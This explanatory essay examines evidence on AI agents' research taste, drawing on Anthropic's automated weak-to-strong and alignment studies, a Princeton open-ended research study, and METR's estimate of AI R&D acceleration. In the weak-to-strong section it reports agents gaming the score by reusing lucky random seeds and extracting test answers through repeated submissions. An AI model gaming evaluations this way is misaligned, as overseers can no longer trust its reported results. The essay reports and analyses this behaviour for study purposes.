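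1. Find a moment when the researcher took a wrong turn and pursued something that sent the session off course for a while.
2. Show a model only the work up to that moment, and ask what it would do next.
3. Ask a separate Claude model, which can see how the session turned out, whether the model or the researcher had the better next step.

In 129 such moments, Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher 51% of the time. Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026.

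The test uses only moments when the researcher chose badly, so the result doesn't show that Mythos Preview has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers. Suppose a researcher and a model are equally good, so that the quality of each one's next step is a random draw from the same distribution. The model would win 87.5% of the time if the test used only the worst quarter of the researcher's steps, and 12.5% of the time if it used only the best quarter.

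Anthropic also ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next step was already strong. The models' suggestions won only about 20% of these comparisons. If models and researchers were equally good, and the selection was equally strict in both sets, the models' two win rates should add up to 100%. They add up to 84%, which would put the models slightly behind the researchers. This estimate is rough, because the selection may have been stricter in one set, and the 20% seems to cover several models, not just the best one.

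A judge who knows the outcome can also be unfair to a sensible decision. Suppose 70% of crashes of a certain kind come from bad data, and a researcher checks the data first but finds nothing wrong. Checking the data was the right decision, but it looks like a mistake in hindsight, and a model that happened to guess the real cause would win. The second set of moments shows that the judge doesn't simply prefer Claude's suggestions. It can't rule out hindsight bias, because the judge also knew that the steps taken in those moments had worked.

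The improvement between models is better evidence than either percentage alone, since both models faced the same moments. A gain of 13 points on 129 moments is about twice its standard error if the two results are independent, so it probably isn't just luck. This skill is part of experimental taste. It doesn't include choosing the problem, which the researchers had already done.

### Nine agents and one score

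In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave AI agents a whole research problem instead of a single decision. The agents had to find ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's answers. The problem stands in for a future one, in which people have to supervise AI systems smarter than themselves. The score for a method is

(*s* − *w*) / (*c* − *w*)

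where *w* is the weak model's accuracy, *c* is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct answers, and *s* is its accuracy after training with the method. If the weak model gets 60% right, the ceiling is 80% and the method reaches 75%, the score is 0.75.

| | Two researchers | Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Tune four published methods | Propose and test methods |
| Time | 7 days | 5 days, or 800 agent-hours in total |
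| Best score | 0.23 | 0.97 |

The agents cost about $18,000, including computing. They clearly achieved far more than the researchers, but the comparison is weak evidence of who has better taste, because the researchers were only tuning existing methods. The agents could also submit as many solutions for scoring as they liked. Each training run took less than two hours, so the agents had time for over 400 runs in 800 hours, even if every agent did them one at a time.

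Some of the agents' gains came from cheating that none of the researchers had predicted. Agents tried many random starting points and built on whichever happened to score best. They also worked out some of the correct test answers by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score rose. Limiting submissions stopped this only when the limit was around ten in hundreds of hours. With unlimited submissions, the agents could practice on the test data, so 0.97 is probably a little too high.

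Results on new problems are a better check. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems, while a second worked on mathematics but not coding. The researchers then tried another of the agents' methods, which had scored 0.78, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by half a point, within the noise. They suspect they applied it badly, since they tried only one simple way of getting the model's opinions. But they also concluded that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data the agents used to find them.

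People did make one important contribution by assigning each agent a different starting direction. A team with assigned directions improved faster and reached a higher final score than a team without them. The agents without directions soon settled on a few approaches, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own answers.

The directions worked best when they were vague. During development, Wen and colleagues also had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, and the agents did much worse with these. Most of the ideas fell into a few kinds, and many that sounded principled didn't work. Agents also did worse with a fixed sequence of steps than when they could first run a quick experiment that used little compute and commit to full training only if it succeeded. These findings come from development runs rather than full-scale tests, but they suggest that the agents'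 judgment was much better once they had some results.

### Ten alignment failures

Anthropic then set its automated researchers to work on ten kinds of misbehavior in AI models, including deception, privacy violations and sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear. Each method's score was the share of the gap to a perfect result that it closed. A second agent read each method before it ran and enforced the rules, such as one that barred Claude from training the other model to copy Claude's own good behavior.

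Claude closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the misbehavior. On deception it averaged 85% over several runs, while methods proposed by six experienced safety researchers under the same rules averaged 20%. The researchers had up to eight hours to devise a method but couldn't test and revise it, whereas Claude made over 150 attempts in one run.

That difference alone could give Claude a large lead. If the quality of every attempt, human or AI, followed the same bell curve, the best of 150 would be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average single attempt. The best human proposal was also much closer to Claude's than the averages suggest. Anthropic says that Claude's best method on deception performed only 20% better than the best human proposal. If Claude's method closed about 85% of the gap, the human one closed between 65% and 71%, without any testing. Anthropic treats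 the result mainly as a case for having Claude find promising methods that people then refine.

These methods carried over better than the one from April. They worked on tests that Claude hadn't seen while developing them, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Claude Sonnet 5 also worked on an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, from before most of its alignment training. In 60 hours Sonnet 5 tried over 50 solutions, and the best closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. The April failure may therefore reflect that particular method, or how people applied it, more than a general weakness of automated research.

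### Taste or many cheap trials

Both studies had cheap trials and a clear score, conditions in which research taste matters least. In the second study, the agents mostly settled on methods that researchers already favored, then improved them over many rounds. On sycophancy, 98% of the proposals used one published technique, which trains a model on its own non-sycophantic answers. People chose the ten failures and the tests for measuring them.

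The agents used judgment in their search, though. Wen and colleagues contrast them with an evolutionary search, which keeps and varies the ideas with the best scores. If an idea fails because training became unstable, such a search may abandon that line of work. An agent can read the training records, fix a wrong setting and try again. This kind of experimental taste makes each trial more useful.

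The agents also succeeded in many directions that the researchers had expected to fail. Good taste would have been a handicap here if it had led people to rule those directions out. Wen and colleagues suggest that if only results count, it is debatable whether research needs taste or just diversity. They say, for example, that an elegant method based on probabilities might do worse than a simple one in which a model learns from its own outputs.

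That argument depends heavily on the price of a trial. The study cost about $22 per agent-hour, so a two-hour training run cost about $44, and one run in each of nine directions cost about $400. If a trial cost $1 million, trying nine directions would cost $9 million before anyone could follow up on the results.

Measuring how much taste the agents have would require giving people and agents the same number of trials. Jaffe and Sherburn's test comes closer to this because it limits both to the same computing time, and the best models in that test did at least as well as the experts. So it would be wrong to attribute all of the automated researchers' success to volume, but we can't tell from either Anthropic study how much of it was due to taste.

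### An open question without a score

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, a July 2026 study led from Princeton University, tested agents on research questions with no score to optimize. In what they call a shadow evaluation, the researchers gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central question of each of two unpublished papers, then asked original authors to review what it wrote. One question was whether a language model's personality traits can be separated and controlled by changing its internal weights. The other was how to detect that changes in the data have made a model for tabular data unreliable.

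The reviewers rejected both papers, scoring the first 2 out of 6 and the second 1. They praised the literature reviews and thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable, even similar to the reviewers' own early ideas. The agents started to go wrong when they had to interpret their results.

- The agent working on personality traits had planned 42 hours of exploration. After five hours it had some basic positive results from its first method, so it ignored the other two it had meant to test.
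- The agent working on tables of data considered six approaches and rejected all of them within 14 hours. It had 110 hours left but never tried a new approach. It argued instead that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

Both agents gave up on ideas after experiments that were too small to settle the matter. If sound ideas pass a quick test only 30% of the time, an agent that drops every idea after one failure will discard 70% of its sound ideas. With a larger test that sound ideas pass 90% of the time, it would discard only 10%. According to *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, the agents always started with their most ambitious hypothesis, so giving up early left them with their weakest.

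Feedback didn't help much. The agents could ask other AI systems to review their drafts, and the reviews included many of the flaws that human experts considered most serious. But the reviews also listed many minor flaws, and the agents treated them all as about equally important. Their own reviewing tool never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds of revision, yet the agents narrowed their claims and added caveats instead of starting again. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient outside reviewing tool.

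A shortage of labor was not the problem either. Both agents used less than half of their budget for running the model, and one declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline. The researchers expect that more time would have produced longer papers with the same central flaws.

They repeated the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol in different software, and the agent failed in much the same way. It spent its $3,000 budget for running the model in just over two days, mostly on going through hypotheses, and had little left to test its best one properly. However, it did find real data that had changed over time, whereas the first agent had mostly made artificial changes.

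The main runs used Opus 4.8, which Jaffe and Sherburn also tested, but the results differed strikingly. The model nearly matched the best experts when every experiment returned a score, but it stopped too early and defended a weak result when it had no measure of how well it was doing. The tasks differed in many other ways, so the missing score may not fully explain the gap. But part of experimental taste is knowing whether a disappointing result comes from a bad idea or a bad test, and a reliable score makes that much easier.

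The evidence is still thin, covering two questions and five runs, two of which were pilots. The reviewers knew an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Reviewing is also noisy. In experiments at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. But scores of 1 and 2 are well below the borderline, so noise probably doesn't explain both rejections.

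Other limitations could have made the agents look worse than they are. A software fault forced one agent to restart 14 times and the other five times, and each restart erased some of the agent's memory of the work. The agents also had to submit a paper, which may have led one of them to write up a negative result. Some of the project's leaders are known for thinking that runaway self-improvement by AI isn't imminent. They disclose this view, and they released the logs so that others can check their interpretation. Their coauthors disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity, lacked judgment or just got stuck.

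The models tested are also no longer the best available. The researchers couldn't test Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic had limited its abilities in frontier AI research. Claude Opus 5.5 did much better than Opus 4.8 on Jaffe and Sherburn's test, and it might also do better on an open question.

### Who sets the direction at AI companies

In June, Anthropic said people still had the advantage in research taste, which includes choosing which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. The company argued that this may not slow AI progress much, because big new ideas arrive years apart and most progress in between comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Even if Claude never acquires good taste, people can spend nearly all their time setting directions and so steer far more work than before.

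The same essay gives a reason to doubt that steering will be so easy. Anthropic's employees were coming up with far more ideas, tools and projects than the company could pursue, and human review of code had become a bottleneck.

By September, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings, and people supervised the work. The estimate also doesn't measure problem choice, since an AI system can lead a project that somebody else picked. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and comes close to automating it fully by the end of that year. The extrapolation assumes that the remaining work, which probably includes the hardest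 decisions, will be as easy to hand over as the first 26%.

METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, interviewed about 15 employees, and concluded that the company was improving its models at around twice its earlier pace, at least on well-specified tasks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had from March 2024 until then, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests the two estimates may differ because the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or because Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than other companies do.

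*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year.

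Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic's public statements had also been more cautious than its private ones. Brinsa notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that the company's public risk report in August said AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version.

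### What a doubling would imply about taste

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as productive. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works out how much more in three steps. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment.

1. Progress comes from both larger training runs and better algorithms. If training compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total. The lower figure fits Redwood Research's assumption that algorithms provide two thirds of progress, and the higher one fits a share of one half.
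2. Better algorithms require both labor and experiment compute. If the two matter equally, a threefold speedup from labor alone takes 3², or nine times, as much of it. Allowing for uncertainty about how much of the speedup is due to AI, Cotra puts the required increase at 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so the required increase keeps growing. Cotra's rough guess for today is 10 times.

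Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold, up from fourfold in the March survey. People tend to overestimate such gains, so the agreement with Cotra's figure is only mildly reassuring.

A tenfold gain would suggest that human judgment is not much of a bottleneck. If the gain came only from AI taking over some of researchers' work, the work they still did could take at most a tenth of their former hours. So if the figure is roughly right, at least one of three things must be true: choosing and interpreting experiments took very little of researchers' time to begin with, people now make those choices faster or less carefully because trials need so little labor, or AI already makes some of those choices well.

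The objection about taste could hold under the first two explanations, since people would still supply the judgment that makes the cheap labor useful. It would be much weaker under the third. The public evidence can't distinguish between the explanations, partly because METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, where someone has already decided what counts as success. Mowshowitz says Anthropic also redacted METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check whether METR looked for a shortage of taste or what it found.
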